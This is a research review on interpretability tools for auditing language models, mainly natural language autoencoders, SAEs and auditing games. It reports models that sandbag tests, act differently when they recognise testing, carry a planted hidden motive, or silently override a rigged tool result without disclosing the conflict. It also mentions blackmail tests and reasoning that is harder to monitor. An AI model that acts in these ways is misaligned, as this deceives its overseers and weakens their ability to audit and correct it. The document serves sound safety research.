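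AuditBench tests one SAE, one way of presenting its latents and one fairly small investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues found that how a tool is set up for the agent matters as much as the underlying technique, though they add that this gap may narrow as agents become more capable. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than flaws that arise in ordinary training. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that the changes fine-tuning makes to a model's behaviour are geometrically concentrated, so researchers can isolate a planted behaviour by comparing the model's weights with the original's. Questioning a model isn't always enough to find a hidden problem. In a 2025 game, auditors who saw only the models' outputs couldn't identify the models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

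### Turning activations into sentences

An investigator with a list of active latents still has to work out what they mean together. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describes an activation in ordinary sentences. Like an SAE, it is trained to reconstruct activations, but it encodes them as text rather than as a few active latents.

An NLA consists of two language models, both made from the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Training works as follows:

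1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages that break off partway through and writes summaries of what a language model would be tracking at that point. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations at the end of each passage, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse.
2. The target model reads new text, and the researchers record an activation *h* from one layer.
3. The verbalizer receives *h* in the place where its prompt would normally have a word, and writes a description *z* of up to about 500 tokens.
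4. The reconstructor sees only *z* and produces a copy of the activation, $\hat h(z)$.
5. The reconstructor learns to reduce the error, and reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to accurate copies.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat many times. Leaving aside some adjustments, such as a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h(z)\rVert^2 .$$

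For example, if one description of an activation leads to a reconstruction error of 0.3 and another to an error of 0.5, training favours the first. The loss does not require the description to be true or even readable. In some early runs that skipped the first step, the text degenerated into nonsense while explained variance kept rising. Reconstruction can therefore be as misleading for NLAs as for SAEs.

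The first step helps keep the text readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether the finished verbalizers encoded hidden information in their choice of words. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced explained variance only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

### What more training bought

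The first step typically produced an explained variance of 30% to 40%, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 60% and 80%. Explained variance grew roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. If each step takes about the same compute, doubling the compute for this stage adds a similar number of percentage points each time.

That pattern can't continue indefinitely. Suppose an NLA explains 38% of the variance after 100 steps and 71% after 10,000. The same gain from another hundredfold increase in steps would bring it to 104%, which is impossible, so progress has to slow down before then.

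The descriptions also became more informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and tested them on five tasks at several points during training. Each task tested whether the descriptions revealed something the researchers knew the activations should contain, such as a user trait implied by the text. Performance improved on all three models, though some gains were small. For example, the score for Opus 4.6 on the classification task rose from 83% to 86%.

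This comes closer than the SAE results to a measured link between compute and insight, because the tests have known answers and measure what a reader could learn from the descriptions. But the published curves plot task scores against explained variance, not compute. The three training runs differed in length and in compute per step, so we can't combine them into a single curve. Most of the information was also available in the text, and a language model that read the whole text would probably have scored highly.

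Explained variance seems to be a useful guide within a training run but a poor one for comparing models. The NLA for Opus 4.6 explained less of the variance than the other two throughout training, yet did best on four of the five tasks. The target models also differ, so these results don't show that the Opus NLA is better.

Further training of verbalizers helped less when the researchers used them as a starting point for activation oracles. They fine-tuned versions of the Opus 4.6 verbalizer from four stages of its training to answer questions about activations. All four did better than a model that hadn't first been trained as a verbalizer, but scores didn't rise steadily from stage to stage, and the version from before reinforcement learning sometimes beat later ones. Starting instead from a model trained to reproduce the text just before an activation was simpler, often worked about as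 well, and took less compute.

NLAs take a lot of compute to train and use. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning raised explained variance from 38% to 71% in a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs (about 580 GPU-hours). The verbalizer is as large as the target model and writes about 500 tokens per activation, so describing every token takes roughly 500 times as much compute as running the target model on the same text. By a similar estimate, finding the active latents of an SAE with 262,000 latents would add only about 5% to the compute of running the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

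### False descriptions

NLAs often make false statements about the text that the target model has read. For example, when given an activation from a passage about Korean history, the NLA for Opus 4.6 referred to a historical source that the passage never mentions. More training compute made the descriptions more informative, but the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat and the quality of the writing declined.

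Statements about the general theme of a text were true more often than those about names or quotations, and statements that recurred across neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true statement from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the differences were too noisy to identify individual errors reliably.

Anyone can check whether a quotation mentioned in a description appears in the text. An auditor cares more about claims that have no such record to check against, such as a suggestion that the model is planning to deceive someone. The verbalizer is itself a capable language model, so it might infer a plausible thought that the activation doesn't contain. An SAE has much less capacity to invent content, because its encoder only computes dot products and applies an activation function.

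Experiments can test some of these statements. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line mentioned a carrot, the descriptions suggested that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit words in a description with mouse words, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and usually chose "mouse" or "house". They reported a success rate of only about 50%, and some verses were incoherent. This is evidence that the description captured something the model used, though only for one rhyme.

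### Audits of Claude before release

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions showed the model treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it answered, based on slight and misleading cues. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

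In another case, SAEs helped confirm a hypothesis that came from NLA descriptions. Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to compute a sum, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. To check, the researchers used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE latent contributes to a particular output. Latents for numbers ending in 91 were active on the original problem, and they influenced the answer more than the latents for the tool's result did.

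Auditors also need to know whether a model recognises that it is being tested, because it might behave better in tests than in real use. In 2025, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress this awareness. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* uses this work as a motivating example. For Opus 4.6, the auditors found the steering directions without a dictionary, by comparing the model's activations on two matched prompts, one of which stated that the model was being tested.

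Researchers can use natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to look for awareness of being tested that a model doesn't put into words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this awareness in NLA descriptions for 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 16% of tests for destructive actions while coding, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The model never mentioned any suspicion in the destructive-action tests.

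Nobody can observe what the model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed as expected. It was generally higher on tests than in real use, rose when they steered the model towards awareness of being tested and fell when they steered it away, and tended to fall when they made the tests more realistic.

The percentages themselves are less informative. A transcript counts as aware if any of 50 randomly chosen tokens has a description that refers to a test. If one description in 1,000 mistakenly referred to a test, and the mistakes were independent, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware. The measure can also miss awareness. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model openly expressed it, partly because the 50 tokens covered only a small part of a long answer.

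### NLAs in an auditing game

To test whether NLAs help investigators, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the Haiku model from the 2025 game. They trained an NLA and an SAE on general text that excluded the invented Oxford documents, then had agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate the model. Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the training data found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of audits. Without an NLA, they found it in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

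The SAE didn't reliably help, with or without the training data. It had latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but apparently none for the idea of a reward-model bias. The NLA's descriptions connected the symptoms to the motive, and some named the Oxford study. But the NLA didn't significantly increase the number of biases the agents found.

The NLA had an advantage over the SAE because its two language models began as copies of the flawed Haiku model, which had already learned about the study in training. The researchers think NLA training draws out this knowledge. An auditor could do the same with a real model, but the descriptions may then come partly from what the verbalizer already knows and not only from the activation.

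The result also depended on choosing the right layer. The researchers used a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a representation of reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but not the underlying idea. An auditor looking for an unknown flaw wouldn't know which layer to choose, and might need to train NLAs on several.

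### Which audits varied the compute

None of these experiments shows how the success rate of an audit changes with the compute used to train an SAE or NLA.

| Test | What the researchers compared | Interpretability compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 game with human teams | Teams with different access | Not varied systematically |
| 2025 game with agents | SAEs trained on different text; one agent and many | Varied for the investigation |
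| AuditBench | 13 sets of tools on 56 models | One SAE; tools cost different amounts |
| 2026 game with NLAs | Different tools and access to training data | One NLA and one SAE |
| NLA tasks with known answers | Stages of training | Varied, but without an audit |

The NLA game came closest to varying training compute. The researchers counted how often ideas related to the hidden motive appeared in the descriptions at different stages of training, using nine prompts. These mentions generally increased, but with an unexplained spike about halfway through. Agents didn't run full audits with the earlier versions, so we don't know whether the extra mentions would have helped them win.

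A comparison of tools should also consider other uses of the same compute. If an audit without an NLA has a 3% chance of success, five independent audits have about a 14% chance of at least one success, similar to a single audit with an NLA. Someone would still have to recognise the right answer among the five reports, and the true rate without an NLA could be well below 3%. But the 2025 agents had already tripled their success rate by pooling runs, so a fair test would give audits with and without an NLA the same total compute.

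### Anthropic's change of priorities

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team said it had moved away from its long-term aim of explaining all the mechanisms of a neural network. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now focuses more on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier.

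Reading a model's written reasoning is a simpler way to monitor it than interpretability, but developers may be losing that option. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also needs to investigate real incidents, such as attacks by AI systems on other people's computers, and often has to find out what led the model to act.

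Lindsey says the concern about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor a model's activations directly. NLAs do this, but when Anthropic introduced them in May, it said they were too expensive to be practical for large-scale monitoring during training. It also warned that their explanations can be wrong, and said it tries to confirm their findings with independent methods before fully trusting them.

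Anthropic's researchers, who trained some of the largest SAEs, no longer focus mainly on breaking models down completely into interpretable parts. This change is only indirect evidence about the returns to larger SAE dictionaries, because a team that needs results within 18 months might stop pursuing a full account of a model even if more compute would eventually produce one.
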